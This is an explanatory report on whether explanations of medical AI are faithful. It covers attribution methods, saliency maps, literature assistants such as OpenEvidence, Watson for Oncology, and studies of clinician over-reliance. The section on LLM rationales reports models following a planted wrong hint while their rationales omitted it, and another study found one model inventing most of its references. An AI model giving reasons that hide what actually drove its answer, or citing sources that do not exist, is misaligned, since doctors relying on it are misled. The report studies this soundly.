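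Some models give steadier rankings. *Ordinal Clinical Outcome Modeling with Temporal Validation to Support Hospital Capacity Planning* repeated the analysis on many resampled versions of its data, and the patient's condition on admission ranked first every time. Rankings are probably easier to reproduce when one factor dominates.

Different attribution methods can disagree far more. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP's ranking of factors with those from LIME and permutation importance. LIME makes small changes to one patient's values and fits a simple formula to the model's responses. Permutation importance shuffles one factor's values among all patients and measures how much accuracy the model loses. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the closest pair of methods scored 0.11. The methods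 measure different things, so none of them has to be wrong, but a doctor who sees only one ranking can't tell that another method would have produced a different one. Such disagreements are common outside medicine too. *Position* (2026) cites a survey in which 84% of practitioners had come across conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

### What would have changed the result

A counterfactual explanation of the woman's alert might read "had the lactate been normal, the risk would be 12%." A program finds this by changing one or more of her values, rerunning the model, and searching for the smallest change that brings the risk below the alert threshold. The statement reliably describes the model because the program has run the model with that change.

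A normal lactate would lower the woman's risk by 18 points, but SHAP assigned lactate only 13. Both figures are correct. A normal lactate would remove the 8 points that come from lactate alone and all 10 that come from its combination with age, whereas SHAP assigned half of those 10 to age. A doctor would therefore be wrong to read "+13" as the amount by which the risk would fall with a normal lactate.

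Several counterfactuals are usually true at once. If the alert threshold is 20%, "had she been 50, the risk would be 18%" also explains the alert, but it is not useful, since her age cannot be changed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a counterfactual may not be clinically useful if the diagnosis changes only after an implausible or excessive modification. Developers can restrict the search to realistic changes, but someone has to decide which changes are realistic. Even a sensible counterfactual can mislead a doctor who reads it as treatment advice. For example, the heart disease model predicts a lower risk when the user deletes blood pressure tablets from the patient's data.

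### Patients like this one

Some systems show similar past cases. A program turns each patient's record into a list of numbers, which can be raw test results or values computed inside the model. It then finds the past patients whose numbers are closest to the current patient's and displays their cases with the outcomes.

Suppose three of the ten patients nearest to the woman had sepsis. Her doctor can open their records and judge whether they resemble her in ways that matter, such as having just had surgery. But in so small a group, three cases are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The patients' outcomes also depended on their treatment, as with the asthmatic patients who survived pneumonia because they received intensive care.

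The cases a system shows explain its recommendation only if the model used them to make it. Some models predict by comparing the patient with others, so those cases are the basis of the prediction. If a separate program finds the cases from the raw test results, it would show the same ten patients whether the model had predicted 5% or 95%.

### Where the classifier looked

A heat map colours the regions of an image that most affected the classifier's output. Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, used three common methods on mammograms:

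- Occlusion blurs a small window, 12.5 mm wide in this study, records how far the cancer score drops, then moves the window along and repeats.
- Grad-CAM uses the classifier's last layer of image features and weights each feature by how strongly a small change in it would alter the score. The map is coarse, with cells of about 6 mm.
- Integrated Gradients starts from a black image, brightens it step by step into the real one, and adds up how much each point contributes to the score on the way.

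A heat map shows the doctor which area of the image influenced the classifier's output, but not which feature in that area did. A bright patch over the woman's lower lung could reflect a cloudy area that suggests pneumonia, or a tube that staff tend to place in sicker patients. The doctor has to interpret the patch herself, and she will naturally think of the cloudy area first.

### Models that a doctor can read

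Some models, such as a short logistic regression, a points score or a small set of rules, need no second program to explain them. The calculation is itself the explanation, so it necessarily matches how the model reached its recommendation. *Towards interpretable, medically grounded, EMR-based risk prediction models* describes surgical risk models that use only well-established risk factors. Physicians usually know these factors but may struggle to combine them into one estimate, and the models combine them in a way physicians can see.

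Reading the weights still takes some care, because the same weight can add more percentage points of risk for one patient than for another. The small sepsis model described earlier starts every patient at −4.0 and adds 1.0 for a fast pulse and 1.6 for high lactate. Under its formula, high lactate raises the risk from about 2% to 8% in a patient with a normal pulse, and from about 5% to 20% in one with a fast pulse.

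A readable model also doesn't show where its weights came from. Anyone reading the pneumonia model could see that it counted asthma as lowering the risk of death, but doctors had to explain why. And a model with hundreds of inputs is hard to read even if each part is simple.

### Plausible or faithful

A doctor can judge whether an explanation is medically plausible by looking at it, but researchers have to experiment on the model to find out whether the explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its recommendation.

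The most direct way to test an explanation is to delete or alter the parts of the input it marks as important. For images, *Soft-CAM* (2025) divides the heat map into small squares, covers the most important ones one by one and records the model's confidence after each step. If the map is faithful, confidence should fall quickly.

The result depends heavily on what replaces the deleted part. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested seven heat-map methods on a classifier of breast MRI scans, using 116 test scans. They scored each method by the classifier's average confidence as they deleted squares, so lower is better. When they painted the squares black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and deletion in random order scored 0.355, almost the same. Nothing in a real scan looks like a black square, and the classifier's confidence probably collapsed for that reason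 alone. When they instead made the classifier skip the deleted squares, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and random deletion scored 0.512.

How an explanation looked was a poor guide to its score in the deletion test. In the malignant case that Poolpol and colleagues display, every method designed to explain a particular diagnosis highlighted the tumour, yet the scores of these methods differed widely. The classifier was right in only 57% of test cases, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to more accurate classifiers.

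Another test replaces the model's learned weights with random numbers and checks whether the map changes. If the map barely changes, it cannot have been explaining what the model learned. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains this reasoning, which comes from earlier work by Adebayo and colleagues. Some maps only trace the edges in a picture, which can look convincing but has nothing to do with the model's decision.

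Jaheen's mammogram study combines several of these tests. It used 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, and counted a hit when the brightest point of the map fell within 5 mm of the tumour. Grad-CAM hit 58% of cancers in breasts with little dense tissue but only 44% in dense breasts, where cancers are harder to see. In 94% to 99% of views, deleting the points the maps marked as most important lowered the cancer score more than deleting the least important ones, so the maps reflected what the classifiers used. The classifiers relied less on the tumour in dense breasts. When the classifiers had random weights, the difference between dense and other breasts disappeared from the Grad-CAM maps, which also suggests that the difference came partly from what the classifiers had learned.

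Much of the difference came from the type of cancer. Dense breasts more often had calcifications, clusters of tiny specks that the maps located less well than solid lumps. After Jaheen adjusted for cancer type and other features of the cases, Grad-CAM still missed 7.6 more cancers per 100 in dense breasts, but chance could explain the remaining difference. The images were digitised films from a single collection, and a radiologist had already found something in every one.

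A map that misses the tumour may therefore accurately show that the classifier was using something else, so the doctor should doubt the label before she doubts the map. A map centred on the tumour is weaker evidence in favour of the label, because, as Poolpol and colleagues point out, a map can overlap a lesion because of the structure of the image or the way software prepared it. Most clinicians have no tests of these maps to consult. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, found that researchers in that field commonly supply heat maps or attributions but rarely evaluate whether clinicians understand them.

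### The rationale that an LLM writes

An LLM's rationale is easier to read than other explanations but harder to interpret. An LLM writes text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so its reasoning can influence its answer only if it writes the reasoning first. Even then, the reasoning may have little effect if the question alone was enough to determine the answer.

Some developers use an LLM to put another model's prediction into words. *Standalone LLM and a Pre-specified Agentic Pipeline for Explaining ICU Mortality Predictions* (2026) examines whether such explanations can be clinically plausible while staying somewhat aligned with the SHAP figures. An explanation can go wrong if SHAP misdescribes the risk model, or if the LLM adds a sensible medical reason that the risk model never used.

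Researchers can test an LLM's stated rationale by planting a hint in the prompt. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) reports that Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that features of a prompt could steer an LLM's answers without being mentioned in its explanations. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tried this on three commercial LLMs from 2025, using 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a line that presented a wrong option as correct.

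| | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the wrong option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint in the rationale | almost never | 51% | almost never |

We should expect an LLM to follow a user who tells it the answer. Its failure to mention the hint is more worrying, because its rationale then gives medical reasons for a choice that had another source. Claude Opus 4.1 often mentioned the hint, but followed it about as often as the other models did. Afolabi and colleagues used an automatic text search to find mentions, and it could have missed subtle ones.

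Other tests remove the facts that an LLM cites. Afolabi and colleagues asked for up to five reasoning steps, each with a quotation from the question, then blacked out one quotation at a time and asked again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) ran a similar test on six other LLMs with 150 questions. Removing a clinical concept that the LLM had cited changed the answer for 23.3% of those concepts. In their example, a newborn has a cleft palate, a small jaw and a malformed heart vessel. GPT-4o-mini kept its answer when they removed the facial features, but changed it when they removed the heart defect.

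Both teams treat a low figure as a sign of reasons made up after the fact. They may be right, but a doctor who diagnoses appendicitis from five findings would not change her mind if one were missing, even though all five could be her reasons. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing one step at a time misses such combinations. The same problem affects Bolla and colleagues' most striking result, that removals changed correct answers less often (21.2%) than wrong ones (39.8%). They suspect that the correct answers came from shortcuts, but a clear case may simply remain clear with one finding fewer.

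Some of the 23.3% may also be noise. When Bolla and colleagues asked each LLM the same question ten times, OpenBioLLM, the least accurate of the six, gave the same answer in only 73% of runs, so some of its answers might have changed without any deletion. In the newborn example, one of the concepts they removed and counted as a cause is DiGeorge syndrome, which is the LLM's own diagnosis and does not appear in the case as they print it.

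Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, ran a more careful test, though on older LLMs. They removed one concept at a time from 30 medical exam questions, collected 50 answers to each version and estimated how much the distribution of answers changed. They then compared each concept's effect with how often the LLM's explanations mentioned it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, GPT-4o 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30, all with wide margins of error.

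One question asked for the best long-term treatment for a 19-year-old who had collapsed at cheerleading practice, refused food and insisted that she was fat. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's explanations mentioned her vital signs every time but never her mental state (she was alert and oriented on arrival), which had the largest effect on its answers. A test that removed only the cited facts would have missed this, but Matton and colleagues also measured the effect of facts that the explanations left out.

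The evidence is not all negative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the LLM will do in similar cases. They gave 18 LLMs short descriptions of people, including patients with possible heart disease, diabetes or returning breast cancer, and asked for a yes-or-no prediction with an explanation. Other LLMs then had to guess what the first would say about a person who differed in one or two features, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

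gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the guesses are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or 33%. Gains for the 18 LLMs ranged from 11% to 37%, and the average for the diabetes questions was 43%. So the explanations contain information about how the LLMs behave.

However, most of that information does not seem to require special access to the LLM's workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced the explanation with one from a different LLM that had given the same answer, the average gain fell only slightly, from 30–36% to 28–33%, depending on the model family. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five guessing LLMs got the answer wrong. In the breast cancer questions, this happened most often when only one of the two patients had received radiotherapy.

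These results are compatible with the failures in the other studies. An explanation can describe an LLM's general tendencies fairly well and still omit what decided the case a doctor is considering. Mayne and colleagues caution that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. None of the four studies tested faithfulness on full patient records or free-text treatment advice, where a doctor would usually encounter such explanations.

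### Checking a rationale as an argument

A rationale can be medically sound without being the reason for the output. In Afolabi and colleagues' study, five physicians rated three LLMs' answers to 30 questions that members of the public had posted online. They flagged invented facts in fewer than 1% of ratings for each LLM. Yet the same LLMs had not disclosed the influence of a planted hint on their answers to exam questions. Medical knowledge alone does not help a doctor notice such an omission.

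The doctor can still check the rationale as an argument. Suppose an LLM writes that the woman's temperature of 38.4 °C, pulse of 115 and rising white cell count suggest a wound infection, and advises antibiotics. The doctor can confirm the three values in the record, judge whether they favour infection over the normal effects of an operation, look at the wound, and consider anything the LLM left out, such as pain or blood loss. If the argument is sound, it supports the decision however the LLM produced it, just as the same argument in a textbook would. Any study the LLM cites needs a separate check, which the next section covers.

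The doctor cannot tell from a sound argument how much independent weight the advice deserves. If the night doctor wrote "probably sepsis" in the notes, the LLM may have taken the diagnosis from there and supplied the reasons afterwards. A remark in the notes is a weaker prompt than a line naming the correct option, so the 74% to 85% in the experiment may overstate the risk. But if the LLM did take the diagnosis from the notes, the doctor will count her colleague's opinion twice. She can check by asking again without the night doctor's remark. If the LLM no longer advises antibiotics, the remark probably mattered more than the rationale suggested.

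## Do cited studies and guidelines show that a recommendation is sound?

The doctor treating the woman with the new hip could consult a literature assistant, which combines an LLM with a search of medical publications. The doctor enters the operation, fever, fast pulse and rising white cell count, and asks whether to start antibiotics. The assistant returns a few paragraphs of advice with a numbered reference after most sentences.

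Those references can supply evidence for the action, but not its clinical basis. None of them describes the woman's case, so the assistant could cite the right guideline, summarise it correctly and still give the wrong advice, because the operation caused her fever.

### How many clinicians use these assistants

OpenEvidence, the best-known assistant in the United States, is free to verified health professionals. In a press release, OpenEvidence (2026) lists the New England Journal of Medicine, JAMA and the Cochrane Library among its content partners and reports a million consultations on 10 March 2026. Infobae's *La herramienta de IA que muchos médicos estadounidenses están utilizando* (2026) cites figures the company gave NBC News: about 65% of US doctors use it, and about 650,000 of them consulted it 27 million times in April 2026.

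Researchers from Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital have since analysed the company's records for a study in JAMA. According to TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?*, the study covered 271 million queries from 952,008 clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026. OpenEvidence's monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265, and in June 2026 they asked an average of 39.5 questions each. OpenEvidence did not fund the study, but it supplied the data and employs three of the authors. *OpenEvidence* (2026), a summary for French-speaking doctors, notes that JAMA's publisher also licenses content to the company.

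The two sets of figures agree on the volume of use, since 703,265 users with 39.5 questions each make about 28 million a month. But the JAMA researchers counted 556,200 physicians over two and a half years, fewer than the 650,000 doctors the company claimed for one month. The company's "doctors" may include nurse practitioners and physician assistants, or the researchers may have left some accounts out.

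Physicians asked about treatment in 33.1% of their queries and about diagnosis in 13.9%. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of their questions were outside their field, where doctors most need help and are least able to notice a wrong answer. According to the editorial published with the study, a reference does not guarantee that the research was interpreted correctly or that it is relevant to the patient.

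### From a question to a list of references

According to a product review, also titled *OpenEvidence*, most medical databases require keywords, but OpenEvidence accepts a long question in ordinary language, including details of the case, and returns a summary with linked references. Products differ in how they get from the question to the summary, but a typical assistant works in four steps.

1. It turns the question into a search. Clinicians often need training to do this well themselves, as *Clinical Evidence Engine* (2021) notes, for example in PICO, a scheme that divides a question into population, intervention, comparison and outcome. For the woman, these might be adults with a fever after surgery, antibiotics now, a rapid investigation first, and death.
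2. It retrieves passages. The usual method, which *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes, is to cut publications into short passages beforehand and convert each one into a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. The program converts the question in the same way and picks the closest passages.
3. The LLM receives the question and the passages, and writes an answer.
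4. The assistant attaches references to the sentences.

A common measure of closeness in the second step is cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the list of numbers for the question and p is the list for a passage. The program multiplies the two lists item by item, adds up the results and divides by the product of their vector lengths, |q| and |p|. Real lists have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. If the question is (4, 3) and a passage on early antibiotics is (3, 4), the similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A passage on exercises after hip surgery at (0, 5) scores 15 / 25 = 0.60, so the program ranks the antibiotics passage higher.

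This score measures whether a passage is about the right subject, not whether the research was any good. A passage from a retracted study of early antibiotics, or from a guideline that a newer edition has replaced, could also score 0.96. The developers have to remove such passages by other means.

*A Dataset for Addressing Patient’s Information Needs* compares three ways to do the last step, using sentences in hospital notes as the sources. The LLM can cite while it writes, write only from a set of sources chosen beforehand, or write the whole answer first and add citations afterwards. With the third method, a citation may match the sentence well without having influenced it.

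Each step can introduce its own fault, and a further one arises when the doctor applies the answer.

| Step | Possible fault | Example for the woman with the new hip |
|---|---|---|
| Search | Misses evidence that matters | The search covers "sepsis" and "antibiotics" but not fever after surgery |
| Retrieval | Finds an outdated guideline, or a retracted or weak study | The answer follows an old edition of the sepsis guideline |
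| Writing | Goes further than the source | "Antibiotics within an hour prevent deaths", when the study found only an association |
| Referencing | Attaches a real source that doesn't support the sentence, or an invented one | The link leads to a paper on pneumonia, or to nothing |
| Use | Applies a sound source to the wrong patient | The study covered patients with septic shock, and her blood pressure is normal |

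The doctor can find most of these faults by opening the reference. She may not find missing evidence this way, because she could check every source on the list without learning that a more relevant study exists.

In July 2026, OpenEvidence announced EvidenceGrade, a display based on GRADE that rates the published evidence behind each answer (OpenEvidence, 2026). The rating could stop a doctor from treating a small observational study as proof. But it covers the evidence that the answer cites, so it can't make up for a study that the search missed. A high rating also doesn't mean that the sentence citing a study describes it fairly.

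### How often the references hold up

*When fluency outpaces provenance* distinguishes three questions about a reference: whether the source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it suits the user's situation. A working link shows only that the source exists. Published error rates vary widely, partly because researchers have not all examined the same question. None of the evaluations described here measured how often an assistant relied on retracted or outdated sources.

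In the newest study, *Promise or Precaution* (October 2026), 11 clinicians in six countries asked OpenEvidence about ten common conditions and stated where they worked. They rated about 88% of the answers as completely or almost entirely accurate. The figures were lower for argument and evidence (75%) and for comprehensiveness (73%). Answers matched management guidelines better when the search came from the United States than when it came from elsewhere. A doctor in Kenya could therefore get an accurate summary of good research that assumes tests or drugs her hospital doesn't have. The study was small, and the clinicians who rated the answers also wrote the paper.

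Researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York compared two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with three general-purpose LLMs (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They used 100 questions that doctors had typed into the hospital's own GPT system, and 12 US physicians rated the answers without knowing which system had written them, heise online's *Medicine* reports. The general-purpose LLMs did better than both medical products, according to EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*. The ranking may not be stable, since physicians judging other questions have preferred OpenEvidence. Still, the NYU results show that a product built around medical literature doesn't necessarily give the better answer. The physicians rated correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, so their scores don't show which system cites best.

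The most detailed figures on whether sources support claims are older. They come from *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), which used a program called SourceCheckup to test seven LLMs on 800 medical questions. Depending on the LLM, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited, and some sources contradicted the answer. Even when GPT-4o could search the web, about 30% of its statements were unsupported, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement.

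An earlier preprint, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), explains the method. GPT-4 wrote questions based on Mayo Clinic pages for patients, UpToDate pages for doctors, and pages from a Reddit forum where the public asks doctors for advice. Each LLM answered the questions and listed sources. GPT-4 then split the answers into single statements, so that a sentence giving the risk of an iron disorder for men and for women became two. It compared every statement with every source, and a statement passed if at least one source supported it. On a sample of 284 pairs of statements and sources, GPT-4 agreed with the majority of three doctors 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time.

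| LLM in the 2024 preprint | Links that worked | Statements with support | Answers with full support |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude v2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated dead links but left three statements in ten without support, partly because GPT-4 with web search gave no sources in more than 20% of its answers, although the researchers had asked for them. If those answers were about as long as the others, no more than about 13% of statements were unsupported in the answers that did have sources. A doctor can see at once that an answer has no references, but she has to read the sources to find unsupported statements in an answer that cites them.

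The kind of question also made a large difference. GPT-4 with web search gave fully supported answers to nearly 80% of the Mayo Clinic questions but only about 30% of the Reddit ones. A single page often answers a Mayo Clinic question, while the Reddit questions are open-ended and need several sources. A question about a 70-year-old with a fever two days after surgery is probably more like the Reddit questions.

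A statement can be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. Wu and colleagues measured only whether the sources backed the statements, and an LLM may well have learned a correct fact in training and attached the wrong paper to it. But the doctor still lacks the evidence that the reference seemed to provide. All the LLMs in the table are several years old, and current ones probably cite better. Developers can also run a check like SourceCheckup before the doctor sees the answer. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* proposes a method based on this idea, called "atomic fact-checking."

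### Satisfied physicians and invented references

If references are sometimes wrong, it matters whether physicians notice. Ben Shitrit, Idan and colleagues (*Real World Human-LLM Interactions*, 2026) worked with five physicians at Soroka University Medical Center in Israel, from internal medicine, obstetric anaesthesia and three branches of paediatrics. The physicians contributed 50 real treatment dilemmas that had led them to consult the literature.

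In the first stage, each physician presented five dilemmas to GPT-4o, o1 (an OpenAI model designed for reasoning) and OpenEvidence, asking up to ten questions per dilemma. In the second stage, each physician sent the researchers five new dilemmas and received four answers to each, all in the same format. Three answers came from the same systems and one from a researcher who had searched the literature by hand. The physicians did not know which was which. They rated all the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, while another researcher checked the references.

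The three systems produced 1,344 references, of which 298 were invented. About 65% of o1's references did not exist, while all of OpenEvidence's were real, so nearly all the invented ones must have come from o1. Of the real references, 88% were relevant to the dilemma and the text they accompanied.

The physicians' satisfaction correlated only weakly and inconsistently with the quality of the references. The median score was 4 in both stages, and physicians were no more satisfied with OpenEvidence for having real sources. They rated the human researchers' answers somewhat higher for reliability, new information and clarity, but the overall scores did not differ significantly.

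Ben Shitrit and colleagues suspect automation bias, but the questionnaire suggests a simpler explanation. Its eight statements covered matters such as relevance, clarity, length and time saved, but none mentioned references, so a physician could have answered them all without opening a source. On this reading, the result shows that physicians don't check references unless prompted, which is less surprising than physicians seeing an invented reference and not minding. It is still a good reason not to use satisfaction as a measure of quality.

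The researchers collected no data on whether the advice was clinically accurate or safe, and the hospital's ethics board did not allow the physicians to base care on it. Satisfaction did not rise with the quality of the references, but the study cannot show whether it rose with the quality of the advice. With five physicians at one hospital, the researchers could also have missed a modest difference between systems.

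The company MedINT sells a platform that combines AI with human checking of sources, so it benefits commercially from evidence that physicians cannot do this checking unaided. Its press release, *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (2026), which has the same title as the paper, states that the hospital's researchers carried out the study with MedINT's clinical team. The paper discloses that several authors work for the sponsor and that a researcher who had not collected the data did the analysis. The press release also claims that satisfaction did not correlate with "factual accuracy or clinical appropriateness", which goes further than the paper because the researchers measured neither. The count of invented references is more trustworthy than the company's interpretation, since anyone can check whether a paper exists.

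Other doctors say they do check the references. In *Exploring the Role of Large Language Models in Primary Care*, physicians in the United States and the Netherlands said that looking at the references assured them of an answer's quality and gave them a sense of security. One preferred the search assistant Perplexity because it names its sources. But finding out whether a source supports the sentence takes much longer than the few seconds needed to see that it is a respectable journal. When researchers evaluated and fact-checked LLM answers for *Using Large Language Models to Address Contextual Questions in Systematic Reviews*, they spent between 10 and 60 minutes on each evidence review. A doctor with a possibly septic patient needs something quicker, and a later section covers what she can do.

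### Research added to another system's advice

An assistant can also look for research on a recommendation that another AI system has made. Qian Yang and colleagues at Cornell University tried this in *Harnessing Biomedical Literature to Calibrate Clinicians' Trust in AI Decision Support Systems* (2023). They first interviewed nine doctors and three clinical librarians about how clinicians settle disagreements. The doctors said they looked up research on the question and considered how good each study was and how closely it applied to the case.

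The team then built a prototype that imitates this. According to Newswise, the screen shows the patient's history and test results on one side and the AI's diagnosis or treatment suggestion on the other, followed by relevant studies. GPT-3, an early LLM, found the studies and summarized each one briefly. Yang told Healio (2023) that the team made versions for neurology, psychiatry and palliative care. The doctors found the studies easy to understand and preferred them to an explanation of how the model worked internally. Many also wanted to know whether clinical trials had validated the tool itself.

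This preference fits evidence-based medicine. The clinicians in the earlier interviews seldom asked for treatment studies, but most of them were discussing risk predictions, whereas Yang's prototypes proposed diagnoses and treatments.

However, one program made the AI's suggestion from the patient's data and another then looked for research on it, so the suggestion was not based on the studies on Yang's screen. If the first program mistook the woman's reaction to surgery for sepsis, the second would find excellent studies of antibiotics for sepsis. The doctor would learn that the treatment works for the condition the AI had assumed, and might feel more confident about a wrong diagnosis.

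The result also depends on what the second program searches for. A search for "antibiotics in sepsis" mostly finds reasons to treat, while a search for "fever after hip replacement" also finds harmless causes. The medical literature is so large that a program searching for support will often find some. When doctors look up research to settle a disagreement, they have two opinions to test and the research may count against either, but a program that searches only for research on the AI's suggestion doesn't test the alternative.

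A single LLM can have the same problem if it writes its advice first and looks for citations afterwards. As with an LLM's written rationale, the doctor can still use the citations to support a decision, but they don't show that the LLM weighed the research before giving its advice.

### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson for Oncology shows what can happen when clinicians mistake expert opinion for research. IBM sold it to hospitals as a system for choosing cancer treatments. It was meant to save physicians time reading the literature and, in a description quoted by The Daily Dot, to offer "evidence-based treatment options based on expert training by Memorial Sloan Kettering physicians". Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer centre in New York, began training Watson with IBM in 2012. Published evidence is very different from the judgement of doctors at one hospital, but the description combines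 them.

In July 2018, the medical news site STAT reported on internal IBM slides from 2017, which the deputy chief health officer of IBM Watson Health had presented. According to the start of STAT's report, reproduced in the AI Incident Database, IBM's medical specialists and customers had found "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations". Customers had also called the product "often inaccurate", according to another report in the database.

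According to the slides, the problem was mostly Watson's training. Engineers and doctors had trained it on a small number of synthetic cases, or invented patients, instead of real patient data. Specialists decided what treatment each invented patient should get, and Watson learned to make similar recommendations. Becker's Hospital Review's *IBM's Watson recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments, STAT report finds* contrasts the specialists' recommendations with guidelines, which Watson could have learned from instead. Only one or two doctors had supplied the recommendations for each type of cancer, according to a press account that Best Practice AI quotes.

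So Watson's recommendations largely copied what one or two specialists would have done. Any article shown beside a recommendation could have been genuine, recent and relevant, but it would not have been the reason for the recommendation. A physician in another country who took "evidence-based" literally might have trusted a New York specialist's habits as much as a clinical trial.

IBM and the hospital disputed STAT's account. IBM told Fortune (2018) that the report was "not an accurate or timely representation", and that Watson now covered 13 cancers and 230 hospitals were using it. Fortune also noted that no patients had been harmed. According to Advisory Board (2018), Memorial Sloan Kettering believed that the unsafe recommendations came from IBM's testing of the system and that no real patient had received them. The hospital had trained Watson on real patients' data before IBM switched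 to synthetic cases. IBM also said that its improvements over the past year included national guidelines for several cancers, including colon and liver.

In a study from January 2018, Watson's treatment choices for breast cancer matched those of one hospital's tumour board, a regular meeting of specialists who plan treatment together, in more than 90% of cases. That agreement is to be expected from a system trained to copy specialists, and it doesn't show that patients live longer or suffer less. According to the slides described in the press account that Best Practice AI quotes, IBM had also designed its internal studies to produce favourable results.

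The slides described a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab, a drug whose label carries a boxed warning against giving it to patients with severe bleeding. A literature search would have found strong support for this recommendation. In the main trial of bevacizumab for lung cancer, published in 2006, patients lived longer on bevacizumab and chemotherapy than on chemotherapy alone. But the researchers had excluded people who were coughing up significant amounts of blood, so a doctor would have had to check who was in the trial to see that it did not apply to a patient like this man.

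## Do explanations help clinicians tell good advice from bad?

An explanation can protect a patient only if it improves the clinician's decision. To test this, researchers have to include some advice they know is wrong. Each decision then has one of four outcomes: the clinician follows good advice, rejects good advice, follows bad advice, or rejects bad advice.

| | Clinician follows the advice | Clinician rejects the advice |
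|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | The patient benefits from the system | Underreliance: good advice goes to waste |
| Advice is wrong | Overreliance: the system's error becomes the clinician's | The clinician catches the error |

A helpful explanation would make clinicians follow more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice. Many studies report only how much clinicians trust a system or how often they agree with it. Both figures can rise while clinicians get worse at catching errors.

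In a made-up example, doctors assess 100 patients using software that labels each one "sepsis" or "no sepsis" and is right about 80 of them.

| | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed | 60 of 80 | 72 of 80 |
| Wrong advice followed | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Agreement with the software | 68% | 86% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 78% |

The developers could truthfully report that the explanation increased agreement and accuracy, but it also raised the share of wrong advice that the doctors follow from 40% to 70%. It made all the advice more persuasive, and accuracy rose only because most of the advice was right. If the software were right about only 60 patients in 100 at another hospital, doctors with the same habits would make 69 correct decisions without the explanation and 66 with it.

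Agreement is also a poor measure because a doctor who would have diagnosed sepsis anyway appears to have followed the advice. Researchers can avoid this by recording the doctor's judgement first, then looking at cases where the software's answer differs. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* reports such figures for dermatologists, who adopted the AI's answer in 139 of 1,384 cases (10%) when their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. When they were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 487 of 569 cases (86%).

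Together, the 86% and the 10% show that these dermatologists rarely changed their minds, whether the advice was good or bad, so the 86% alone isn't evidence of good judgement. They corrected 139 errors and lost 82 correct answers, a net gain of only 57. By contrast, the clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* accepted the AI's answer in 395 of 499 disagreements, and 379 of those final diagnoses were correct. Accepting most advice worked well there because the AI was usually right when it disagreed with them.

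### Wrong advice and heat maps

Wrong advice can badly mislead clinicians even when it comes with no explanation. *Augmentation or erosion*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked after seeing a suggested rating, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the product credible, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figure fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

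In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested whether explanations help clinicians spot such errors. They asked 457 US hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing patients' breathing problems. Every participant saw some predictions from a standard model and some from a deliberately biased one, such as a model that predicted pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Half also saw a heat map of the chest X-ray, which could show that a biased model was using irrelevant parts of the image.

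Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 with heat maps. The biased predictions lowered it by 11.3 points, or by 9.1 with heat maps, but chance could explain this 2.3-point difference. So the heat maps did not noticeably increase the harm from biased predictions, but they did not noticeably help clinicians resist bad advice either, which is what many people want explanations to do.

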